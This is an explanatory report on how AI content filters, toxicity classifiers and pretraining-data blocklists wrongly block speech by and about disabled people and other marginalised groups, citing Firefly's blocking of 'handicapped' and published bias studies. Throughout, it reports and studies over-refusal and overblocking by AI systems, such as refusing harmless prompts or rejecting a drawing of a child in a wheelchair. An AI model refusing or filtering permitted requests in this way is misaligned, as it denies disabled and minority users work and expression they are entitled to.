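# How AI content filters wrongly block speech by and about disabled people and other marginalised groups

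## Where generative AI systems filter content, and what over-filtering means

Generative AI systems, which produce text or images on request, use content filters. These are rules and models that keep out material developers do not want the system to learn from or produce. Over-filtering means removing, blocking or refusing content that the filter's own policy would allow. These mistakes can be more common in text and images by or about some groups, including disabled people, people with mental health conditions, and racial, religious and sexual minorities.

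On 30 April 2023, a wheelchair user complained on Adobe's community forum about Firefly, the company's image generator, then in beta. The user had typed "the handicapped symbol on a sticker" to make a sticker for their wheelchair, and Firefly returned the message "One or more words violate Firefly user guidelines and were removed". The user asked how a word that wheelchair users meet every day could break the rules (*P: Show words omitted from prompt or violates content guidelines*, 2023). An Adobe employee replied on 3 May that the company had listed "handicapped" as a potentially derogatory term. A second wheelchair user objected that the word is not derogatory by itself. On 16 May, Adobe blamed an internal miscommunication and removed the word from its list, and the change reached Firefly by 23 May.

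Adobe's current guidelines, from May 2026, forbid hateful content that "attacks or dehumanises a group" on grounds that include disability. A wheelchair symbol does neither, and Adobe conceded the mistake, so this is an unusually clear case of over-filtering. With most complaints, outsiders have to guess whether the filter was wrong.

The list that caught the word was meant to prevent harm, though. Adobe's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* names racial slurs and the protection of children as good places to start. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, worries about convincing fake images of real people, including sexual ones. Filters should also protect disabled people, and the hate that OpenAI's moderation service is designed to detect includes hatred based on disability status. A filter can therefore fail disabled people by letting insults through or by removing their own words.

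### From web page to finished picture

Suppose the wheelchair user eventually gets the sticker, photographs it on the chair, and posts the photo on a blog with a few paragraphs about daily life.

A developer building a new model first gathers web pages. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the company's own crawler, GPTBot. It puts the training data at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than a billion images. OpenAI designed GPTBot to obey site owners who opt out and to avoid password-protected pages. Public blog posts are collected, but bloggers aren't told whether theirs were included. Conversations in members-only support groups are left out, so some of what disabled people write to each other is missing before any filter runs.

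Developers next filter the data before training. Some filters are blocklists, which remove any item containing a listed word. Others are classifiers, models that score each item. A quality filter keeps pages that resemble a chosen set of good text, and a toxicity classifier estimates how likely people are to judge a text abusive or offensive. OpenAI mentions filtering illegal material with keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. It says little about its other filtering except that it was for quality and safety. It doesn't say how much it removed or whose pages those were. A filter could remove the blog post at this stage because it contains the word "handicapped" or a paragraph about pain or sex, and neither the blogger nor any later user would find out.

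The developer trains the model on the data that remains after filtering, then trains it in how to respond. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's models learn to follow its policies through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good responses. This safety training uses example requests and judgments of the answers, and it makes the model tend to answer some requests and decline others. When this tendency goes too far, the result is over-refusal, in which the model declines requests that it should answer. The user sees the refusal but not the training that produced it. Milder effects are harder to spot, and OpenAI also looks for excessive or judgmental caveats in answers to harmless requests.

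Suppose a second person asks an image generator for a sticker like the one on the blog. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes two checks on such a request. A language model compares it with policy, and then a separate monitor examines the text and any uploaded pictures. Either can stop the request. A separate model of this kind, which labels prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe while a system is in use, is called a guardrail model. Developers who do not want to build one can send content to a moderation API, an online service that returns flags or scores. OpenAI's API gives each category a score between 0 and 1, and the company tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. Microsoft's Azure service blocks by default and returns an error indicating which category triggered the filter. The error goes to the developer's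 software, and the developer decides what to show the user.

Adobe explains that when Firefly would not accept a whole prompt, it could drop a word and draw the rest, or block the prompt and draw nothing. In the first case, "Vanna White dancing", which names a television celebrity, became "a woman dancing". The sticker request got the first response, so Firefly presumably drew some symbol on a sticker. Neither message named the offending word. Adobe had decided not to show the words, but an employee wrote in March 2023 that the company might revisit that decision.

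Users were left to experiment. One reported in June 2023 that "lesbians on a date in space" kept producing a safety message while "two women on a date in space" did not. This is a single account, but only the identity changed between the two prompts, which suggests that it triggered the filter. The cause is harder to identify in *Firefly blocking original reference image*, a complaint from Giancarlo_Medeiros5534 (2026), who had drawn a smiling child in a wheelchair and wanted to turn the drawing into a video. Firefly rejected the image. The only reply attributed this to the child's presence, claiming that Adobe's products won't generate anything involving children. The filter may have reacted to the child, the wheelchair or something else in the drawing, and the user had no way to tell. Adobe's *Prompts can't be processed* advises users to reword a blocked text prompt in line with the guidelines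 and try again.

If the prompt passes, the model generates a picture, but the system can still intervene in ways that are less visible to the user. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT rewrote requests before they reached the company's image generator of the time, partly to make them comply with its guidelines. When a classifier detected a sexually suggestive result, the system ran the prompt again with a setting that steered the drawing away from such images. The user gets a picture and may not realise that the system changed the request. Filtering of the training data would also affect the picture. If filters had removed many photographs of wheelchairs, for example, the model would draw wheelchairs poorly, and the user would see no error message.

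The output check comes last. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI runs its monitor over the finished image and withholds it if the monitor finds a violation, so a user with an acceptable prompt may still get no image. For text, OpenAI warns that a refusal, or any other careful answer, can trigger a flag merely because it discusses something harmful. An answer to a disabled teenager asking how to deal with insults at school could plausibly trigger one too.

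### Counting the errors

A false positive is an acceptable item that a filter marks as violating. A false negative is a violating item that it lets through. Take an invented batch of 1,000 captions, 50 of which break the policy:

| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 45 | 5 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Allowed by the policy | 95 (false positives) | 855 | 950 |
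| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the filter wrongly marks, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. It is easily confused with the share of removals that were wrong, which is 95 out of 140, or about two thirds. The two figures differ so much because acceptable captions were far more common than unacceptable ones. A developer who quotes only the 10% will make the filter sound much more accurate than one who quotes the two thirds.

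An overall false positive rate can also hide a higher rate for one group. Suppose that 50 of the 950 acceptable captions mention a disability, and that 15 of the 95 wrongful removals come from those 50. The false positive rate for captions mentioning disability is then 30%, three times the overall rate, but the table does not show this. OpenAI acknowledges in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) that its moderation model may be biased towards certain demographic attributes, because such bias is common in training data.

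Most classifiers produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which the filter acts. With a lower threshold, the filter in the table might catch 49 of the 50 violating captions but wrongly remove 190 acceptable ones. With a higher threshold, it might wrongly remove only 20 acceptable captions but miss 15 violating ones. Microsoft instead grades text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), and its default threshold is medium for both prompts and answers.

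Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Improving the classifier can reduce one while barely increasing the other. OpenAI did this with DALL·E 3's filter for sexually suggestive images. On one internal test, the first version caught 88.9% of such images and wrongly flagged 22.3% of acceptable ones. After better tuning and cleaner training data, the filter caught 88.1% and wrongly flagged 10.4%. These figures pool all the images in the test, so they do not show whether the filter improved for every group.

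Some published safety tests cannot detect over-filtering. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts it wrote to produce violating images, and reported that 1.09% of them got a violating image past every safeguard in one version of the model and 1.41% in the other. Those figures measure false negatives. The test included no acceptable prompts, so a false positive rate cannot be calculated from it.

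### Why developers accept so many false positives

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) gives an unusually frank account of this kind of filtering. Before training the image generator, the company ran classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content over hundreds of millions of captioned images. It set the thresholds to favour recall, the share of violating items that a filter catches, over precision, the share of removals that are correct. OpenAI reasoned that a developer can always train a model on more data later, but that removing what it has already learned is much harder. The filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, which must have been around ten million images or more, and by OpenAI's own account most of them broke no rule.

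This argument is reasonable for training data, but it depends on developers later teaching the model what it missed, which they can only do for gaps they know about. A lack of pictures of prosthetic limbs, for example, might go unnoticed for years if nobody on the team thinks to ask the model for one. The argument also applies poorly to prompt and output checks, where a developer can loosen a rule without retraining anything, as Adobe did with "handicapped".

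At those later stages, companies have a different reason to filter broadly. One sexual deepfake of a real person can severely harm the victim and the company's reputation, while a wrongly blocked sticker mostly just irritates one user. Adobe calls its approach "safeguard then scale", which means starting with broad restrictions and easing them as the classifiers learn and users send feedback. It also warns that long lists of banned words can do damage because the models miss nuance. The forum thread supports this warning. Adobe employees acknowledged in April 2023 that Firefly was not yet interpreting context or intent, and within days they were also taking "brutalism" and "ominous" off the list. In practice, this approach leaves the people whom the filter wrongly blocks to find and report its mistakes.

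### Content about a group, content by its members, and requests from them

Research on over-filtering measures several things that are easily confused. Content about a group mentions or depicts it, whoever made the content, such as a news report on deaf schools or a drawing of a wheelchair. Content by members of a group is anything they write or make, on any subject, such as a blind programmer's post about databases. Requests from members of a group are what they ask a system to do, and the system may have some information about who is asking.

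Firefly's block was a failure in handling content about disabled people. A list of banned words doesn't identify who is typing, so Firefly would have dropped "handicapped" from anyone's prompt. Wheelchair users were affected more only because they have more reason to type the word.

Self-harm filters show how content by members of a group can fare worse than content about them. On Microsoft's scale, a plain statement that bingeing and purging may be a warning sign is rated safe. A plea for advice from somebody struggling with thoughts of self-harm is rated low, which the default setting allows. The medium level, which the default setting blocks, covers wishes and personal experiences concerning self-harm or suicide. A clinician's general sentence about suicidal wishes could therefore pass while a patient's first-person account of them is blocked. That block would not count as over-filtering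 by the definition used here, since the filter would be applying its policy as written. Error rates measure a filter only against its own rules, so they can miss rules that restrict one group more than another.

A chatbot can treat the same request differently depending on who sends it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and self-harm when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18, and to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. Those signals concern age and risk, but a user's mention of a psychiatric diagnosis may have a similar effect. Researchers could test for this by sending the same request with and without the diagnosis. Running sentences like "I am a deaf person" through a toxicity classifier tests only how it scores text about deaf people. It does not show whether the classifier removes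 deaf people's own posts more often than other people's, or whether a chatbot refuses more of their requests.

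## Why toxicity classifiers misjudge sentences about disability and identity

In 2019, researchers at Google published the scores that Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, had given to some very short sentences. "I am a deaf person" got 0.44, "I am a blind person" got 0.39 and "I am a person with mental illness" got 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1. "I am a tall person" got 0.03. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched Perspective API as a free service in 2017, and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. The scores appeared in Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues' *Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2019) and again in their fuller paper, *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020) (NLP is natural language processing, the analysis of text by software). These scores are untypical,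 because the same researchers found far smaller effects in a much larger experiment.

### How a word becomes evidence of abuse

Developers train toxicity classifiers on comments that people have already labelled. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, describes a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not, counting it as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it was likely to make a reader leave the discussion. During training, the model guesses a label for each comment, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the guesses closer to the raters' labels. The model learns whatever patterns help it match those labels, without being told which words are insults.

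One such pattern was the word "gay", which appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a separate test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same rate, 500 of every 100,000 comments would contain "gay", and 288 of those would be toxic. That is about 58%, six times the overall rate, so a model that raises its score whenever the word appears would match the raters' labels more often than one that ignores it.

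A model can in principle learn from the surrounding words that "I am a gay man" is harmless. But it needs enough harmless examples, and the whole dataset had only about 270 harmless comments containing "gay". Early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so a brief statement of identity resembled them in both length and vocabulary.

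Dixon and colleagues made 77,000 test sentences, half toxic and half harmless, by inserting about 50 identity terms into templates. The terms included "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed" but no psychiatric condition. False positive rates varied widely between terms. The gaps narrowed when the researchers added harmless text containing the worst-affected terms to the training data, but not when they added the same amount of random text. This is good evidence that imbalance in the training data caused much of the error.

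### Skewed samples and mistaken labels

Even if the Wikipedia raters labelled every comment correctly, the model would still have learned to associate the word "gay" with toxicity because of sampling bias in the comments collected. Abusers name the groups they attack, and if few other people in the sample mention those groups, their names appear mostly in abuse.

Annotation bias is a fault in labels that arises when raters misread a dialect or take offence at a reclaimed word, a former slur that members of the group now use among themselves. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for it in two collections of tweets labelled by paid online workers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. Researchers often use these collections to train hate-speech classifiers. Sap and colleagues used a statistical model of vocabulary to estimate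 which tweets were in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. The more a tweet resembled the dialect, the more likely workers were to label it "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection).

That correlation could have other causes, such as how the original researchers gathered the tweets, so Sap and colleagues asked new workers to rate 1,351 of the tweets under different conditions. In 42.5% of their ratings of African American English tweets, workers given no information about dialect said the tweet could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the tweet's likely dialect and asked workers to treat it as a clue to the writer's race. The tweets were the same in both conditions, so at least part of the original association came from the raters. The experiment doesn't establish which set of ratings was right, because about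 three quarters of the workers were White and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Classifiers then learn the raters' habits. One that Sap and colleagues trained on the smaller collection marked 46.3% of inoffensive African American English tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in what they call White-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was nonetheless higher on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, probably because the workers had labelled most of those tweets offensive, so mistakes on the few inoffensive ones hardly affected the total. The 46.3% figure may also be too low, because if a worker wrongly labelled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier did the same, the result was counted as correct.

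The problem has persisted since the classifiers of 2019. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested a more recent toxicity model on the two kinds of English and found a higher false positive rate for African American English at every threshold except the extremes. The median toxicity score for posts in African American English was only about 0.05, though, so an ordinary threshold would not flag most of them.

These results concern text written by Black Americans on any subject, while the tests on "gay" and "deaf" concern text about a group, whoever wrote it. Researchers studying disability have mostly done the second kind of test, but there are reasons to expect annotation bias too. Autistic people have reclaimed some terms, and *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) recommends that neurodivergent people inform the labelling so that classifiers can tell those terms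 from hate speech. Jigsaw's instructions to raters may also have contributed. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that raters could label a comment toxic because it was rude or because it seemed likely to make people leave the discussion, although the public definition required both. A frank, polite comment about incontinence or suicidal thoughts could meet the second condition, but it is unknown whether raters labelled such comments toxic.

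### Replacing pronouns with disabilities

The sentences at the start of this section are too few to show how Perspective treated disability in general. To find out, Hutchinson and colleagues compiled 56 English phrases that refer to disabled people and used guidelines from three American organisations to sort them into recommended and non-recommended phrases. The recommended phrases included "a blind person" and "a person with depression", while the non-recommended ones included "an insane person" and "a cripple".

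They took 1,000 random sentences containing "he" or "she" from a collection of Reddit comments and replaced the pronoun with each phrase in turn. Then they subtracted the original sentence's toxicity score from the new one. Nothing else in the sentence changed, so the difference measures the phrase's effect.

| Phrases about | Average change, recommended | Average change, non-recommended |
|---|---|---|
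| Sight | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Hearing | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| Mental health | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Down's syndrome | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Mobility | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Cerebral palsy | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| All disabilities | +0.007 | +0.057 |

The average rise in toxicity score for recommended phrases, 0.007, is close to zero. The paper says that all categories of disability are associated with some toxicity, but the average score fell slightly for recommended phrases about mobility, cerebral palsy and epilepsy. A moderator would want some of the larger rise for non-recommended phrases, since several of them are slurs. But that list also includes "a disabled person" and "a paraplegic", which many people call themselves. Style guides disagree about such wording, so a classifier that follows one guide will penalise people who prefer another.

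A filter acts only when a score crosses its threshold, so a small average change in scores can still matter. Hutchinson and colleagues noted in the 2019 paper that a change that carries a comment across that threshold has different consequences from an equal change that doesn't. An average rise of 0.02 could mean that every sentence rose by 0.02, which would rarely matter, or that one sentence in 20 rose by 0.4 and the rest stayed the same, in which case the filter would block many harmless comments. The researchers reported averages but not how many sentences crossed a threshold, so the experiment gives no false positive rate.

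They also tested BERT, a Google language model that developers used to build many classifiers. They gave it sentences such as "a deaf person is", followed by a blank, and recorded the ten words it ranked most likely to fill the blank. A separate Google model classified each word as negative or not. For people without a disability, 18% of the words were negative. The share was 35% for phrases about mobility, 29% for sight and 28% for hearing, but 19% for mental health and 9% for Down's syndrome. The most common negative word for disabled people was "punished".

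BERT's associations were worst for mobility, although recommended phrases in that category had slightly lowered Perspective's scores. For mental health, BERT's associations were close to normal, but one of Perspective's scores was alarming. The two models had learned different things about the same people, so a test of one classifier is a poor guide to another.

### How much a mention of mental illness shifts the odds

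Hutchinson and colleagues looked for the source of such associations in 405,000 online comments that Jigsaw had released for a public competition on this kind of bias. Annotators had marked which comments mentioned a disability. Psychiatric or mental illness came up in 4,889 comments, and each of the other types of disability in fewer than 100. Raters had labelled 21% of the comments mentioning psychiatric or mental illness as toxic (1,030 of 4,889), compared with about 8% of all comments in the dataset.

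Those figures are enough to estimate how strongly a mention of mental illness counts as evidence of toxicity. The odds of a toxic label are the number of toxic comments divided by the number of non-toxic ones:

- all comments: 8 / 92 = 0.087
- comments mentioning mental illness: 1,030 / 3,859 = 0.267

The second figure is about 3.07 times the first, so when a comment mentions mental illness, the odds that raters labelled it toxic are about three times the usual odds.

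If a classifier would score a comment 0.30 based on the rest of its wording, the odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 3.07 gives odds of 1.32, which convert back to a score of 1.32 / 2.32, or about 0.57. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would then remove the comment, although the writer has added nothing abusive.

This calculation assumes that, among toxic comments, those that mention mental illness otherwise use the same words as those that don't, and that the same is true among non-toxic comments. Hutchinson and colleagues' own analysis shows why this assumption fails for real comments. They built a set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, both with and without a mention of mental illness, and looked for words that were unusually common alongside the mention. Many concerned symptoms and care, but "guns", "drugs", "police" and "addicts" also ranked high, and "homeless"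 had a stronger association than "treatment". If "guns" has already helped to raise a comment to 0.30, multiplying by three counts some of the same evidence twice.

Language models represent a word partly by the words that appear near it, so a model trained on text that often mentions "mental illness" beside "guns" may carry that association over to a sentence about therapy. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that such associations likely contribute to the toxicity scores, but they didn't test this by training a model on different text.

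Perspective's actual scores don't fit the calculation well. "I am a person" scored 0.08, and tripling the odds would raise that to about 0.21. The version that mentions mental illness scored 0.62, a nineteenfold increase in the odds. In the Reddit sentences, recommended phrases about mental health raised the score by only 0.02 on average. Tripling the odds would have raised it more, unless nearly all the sentences started with scores close to zero. Presumably the phrase has a large effect in a sentence of five or six words, while the other words in an ordinary comment dilute it. But people do write very short comments about themselves, in profiles and introductions to a group.

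The dataset contained too few comments about deaf or blind people to explain the scores for "deaf" and "blind". Those words may have become associated with toxicity through insults like "are you blind?", which are not about disabled people.

### Disability terms in later tests

Two later papers used the swapping method on Detoxify, a free library of toxicity classifiers trained partly on Jigsaw's competition data. Venkit and Wilson (2021), in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, and Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, collected Reddit and Twitter posts about disability and replaced "disabled" or "disability" with other terms. In the 2023 paper, everyday words ("autistic", "deaf", "blind", "physically handicapped" and "mentally handicapped") averaged a score of 0.48 on the older of two models and 0.25 on the newer. Ordinary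 adjectives such as "new" averaged 0.07 and 0.04. Clinical terms such as "hearing loss" and "autism spectrum disorder" scored only slightly higher than the adjectives, at 0.10 and 0.07.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In the 2021 paper, the older model averaged 0.30 on tweets and 0.22 on Reddit comments for the same everyday words. In the 2023 paper, everyday words raised scores by only 0.06 and 0.10 in simple test sentences such as "My deaf neighbour has a butterfly garden". The average also includes "mentally handicapped", which many readers would find offensive. But Venkit and Wilson found that "autistic", which is what many autistic people call themselves, was one of the two highest-scoring terms. Both models would score "I'm autistic" as more toxic than "I have autism spectrum disorder". The newer model failed the test even though Jigsaw had designed the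 data behind it to reduce this kind of bias.

The broadest check of commercial services is *Lost in Moderation* (2025) by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues. In 2024 they sent more than five million queries to moderation APIs from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. To find which words caused the mistakes, they hid words one at a time and checked how the scores changed. "Disabled", "mentally", "gay", "jews" and "hindu" were among the words that made the APIs more likely to label harmless text as hate.

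Hartmann and colleagues found large differences between the services. They used a measure on which 100% means a service always ranks hateful text above harmless text, and 50% is no better than guessing. On real online comments, half of them about disability, Amazon scored 96%, Perspective 95%, OpenAI 83%, Microsoft 67% and Google's general text moderation service 45%. Google owns both Perspective and the lowest-scoring service. Perspective also made fewer mistakes than the others on neutral sentences that merely named a group, which suggests that Jigsaw had fixed some of the problems Dixon and Hutchinson found.

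The audit's swapping test covered eight groups, but it supported no firm conclusion about disability because the template sentences contained no disability terms and the real sentences contained very few. For gay people, the same test found a clear bias in every service. The services also let through much hatred of disabled people, and *DisaBench* (2026) cites research in which models rated harm to disabled people as less serious than disabled raters did.

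### What is left when Perspective closes

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access after February and is not directly helping users move to another service.

Perspective's closure makes old results on disability impossible to check. Checking them was already hard, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving each version a number that researchers could cite. According to Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review, when researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The score of 0.62 for "I am a person with mental illness" therefore describes only one version of the model, from 2019 or earlier.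 Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but the archive can't score new sentences, so nobody will be able to repeat the pronoun experiment with, say, "a person with bipolar disorder".

Outsiders also cannot find out how much of the bias came from sampling and how much from annotation, because Jigsaw never documented who the raters were. The review recommends that Jigsaw release its model versions and its instructions to raters before the service ends. Jigsaw's labels will remain in use either way. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on them, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. Developers of language models also used Perspective to filter their training data.

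## Removing text before a language model is trained

A woman might write a blog post of about 1,200 words describing her three weeks on a psychiatric ward. She might mention the food, the boredom, a nurse she liked and the tablets that ended her interest in sex, and call herself mentally ill. A developer gathering text for a language model might run the post through a blocklist, a toxicity classifier and a quality filter, each of which could remove it for a different reason.

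### A word list made for a search box

The blocklist is the simplest of these filters, and a single match would remove the author's whole post. Researchers at Google used one to build C4, a dataset they drew from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and used to train the language model T5. Their list includes "sex", so it would remove the post about the ward. The post would probably have stayed if the author had written "libido" instead. A politely worded post that called for locking up psychiatric patients for life would probably have stayed too.

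Shutterstock, a company that licenses stock photographs, compiled the list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), to keep such words out of search suggestions and recommendations. It chose them by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and conceded that the answer was subjective and varied between cultures. That test suits a search box, where a badly chosen word means the user misses one suggestion, but in C4 the same word removes every page that contains it.

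*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), which contained 21% of the tokens. By those figures, removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and surviving ones about 430. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, so a full account of a hospital stay is more likely to be removed than a short notice about visiting hours.

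The researchers then sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters were largely sexual, and these held 31% of the documents. Other clusters concerned science, medicine and health, or law and politics. Removing the other 69% was not always a mistake, since a page about politics can contain racist abuse, but the list was clearly catching much besides pornography.

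Dodge and colleagues also searched for 22 sets of identity terms covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, but not disability. Words for sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. These shares are rough because the sample was small, and most of the sampled pages were the kind of material the list was supposed to catch.

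The largest disparities concerned dialect. Using a statistical model built from tweets and US census data, Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to the variety of English it most resembled, and then calculated how many documents of each variety the list had removed:

| Variety of English | Share removed by the list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
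| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

These are removal rates, not false positive rates, because nobody checked how many of the removed documents were acceptable. After filtering, 0.07% of the documents in C4 were in African American English.

The dialect labels are also unreliable. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same dialect model to extract texts from C4, then asked three native speakers of African American English, all trained in linguistics, to judge 1,054 of them. The annotators found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9, where the model was most confident. Many of the remaining high-scoring texts were lists of search terms and performers' names, such as Lil Wayne. The 42% therefore covers a mixture of real dialect, song lyrics and junk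 pages, and it is unclear how much of each the list removed.

The list did remove some real dialect. Deas and colleagues used another model to look for 17 grammatical features of African American English, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and found that all 17 were rarer after the list was applied. The omitted "is" was the most common feature in the unfiltered text but far less prominent in C4. The list contains no grammatical features, so it must have removed these sentences because of other words on the same pages.

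In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested another list of hate terms, which other researchers had already refined. "Married to" was among its five most frequent matches, so the list might flag the ward post if its writer said she was "married to" someone.

### Scoring the post for toxicity

A toxicity classifier can take account of the words around "sex", so it might keep the post that the blocklist removes. But it may treat the phrase "mentally ill" as a sign of toxicity. The Allen Institute for AI built its open dataset Dolma using a small classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw's raters had labelled. This classifier may have learned the association between mental illness and abuse that Hutchinson and colleagues found in another of Jigsaw's collections.

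Perspective once gave the sentence "I am a person with mental illness" a score of 0.62. A filter that scores a post one sentence at a time would remove that sentence at a threshold of 0.5 but keep it at 0.8, the threshold Stranisci and Hardmeier used when they tested Perspective.

What the developer does with a flagged sentence matters as much as the classifier's threshold for flagging it. Suppose a patient's post about a hospital stay has 80 sentences, all harmless, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, independently of each other. The chance that it flags at least one sentence in the post is 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55%. If the developer discards every page containing a flagged sentence, more than half of harmless posts of this length are lost, even though the classifier is right about 99% of harmless sentences. If the developer removes only the flagged sentences, nearly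 all of the text survives. But a removed sentence may be the one in which the patient names her illness, and the remaining text may then describe bad food and boredom without explaining where she was or why.

To see whom real filters remove, Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. They identified mentions of people in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and grouped them by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. They ran seven filters over the text and counted how many mentions each one removed. Five of them are shown here:

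| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

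The toxicity classifiers removed very little, but Dolma's classifier removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men. Part of that gap reflects subject matter. Among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. A developer who wants no pornography in the data would call many of those removals correct. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not judge individual removals, so their figures don't measure how often the filters were wrong.

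The classifiers also disagreed with each other. Only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged were also flagged by profanity-check, which the developers of an older dataset, the Pile, had used. Whether a sentence from the ward post survives could therefore depend on which free tool the developer used. Dolma's classifier also made at least one documented mistake on a medical subject. It flagged a plain description of how warts are examined, which Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) quote in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*.

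### Resembling Wikipedia

Quality filters remove far more text than the others, and they do so without looking for anything offensive. The developer picks some reference text, such as Wikipedia articles, books or pages that Reddit users have linked to, and trains a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. In a common version, each word has a weight, positive if it is typical of the reference text and negative if it is typical of everything else. The classifier adds up the weights for a page to get a sum, s, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

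score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If the weights for the ward post added up to −3, its score would be about 0.05. A score that low can still rank high, because few web pages read like an encyclopaedia. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran a classifier of this kind with Wikipedia as the reference, and a page needed a score of only about 0.058 to be in the top tenth. Whether the post was kept would depend on the developer's threshold, or partly on chance if the developer used the scores to set the odds of keeping each page, as GPT-3's developers did.

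Mistakes are hard to define for a quality filter because it is built to favour text that resembles its reference text. If it removes a patient's plain first-person account for being unlike Wikipedia, it has worked as designed. False positive rates are therefore of little use, and researchers have instead examined whose pages the filter removes.

Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page, and used that page to work out the site's subject, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, the person's occupation and the country. They then ran ten filters on one other page chosen at random from each site. Five were quality filters based on reference text, one was a set of simple rules, and four were programs that check whether a page is in English. Because the filters scored pages on different scales, the researchers compared them by looking at which pages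 fell in roughly the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring tenths.

Almost all of the filters favoured individuals over organisations. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. The simple rules removed 25.9% of pages by individuals and 28.3% of pages by organisations. Many of the organisations were shops with short, repetitive product pages.

The rules removed 19% of pages from sites in the blogging cluster, one of the lowest rates for any subject. But three of the reference-based filters put between 16% and 21% of these pages in the bottom tenth of scores, compared with 10% of all pages. Two of those three also put 16% and 18% of them in the top tenth. Blogs evidently vary a great deal, and the ward post could get a very high or very low score. All five reference-based filters also tended to give lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious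 occupations, although the effect was small. The filter based on pages that Wikipedia cites put 21% of pages by people who called themselves "mommy" in the bottom tenth.

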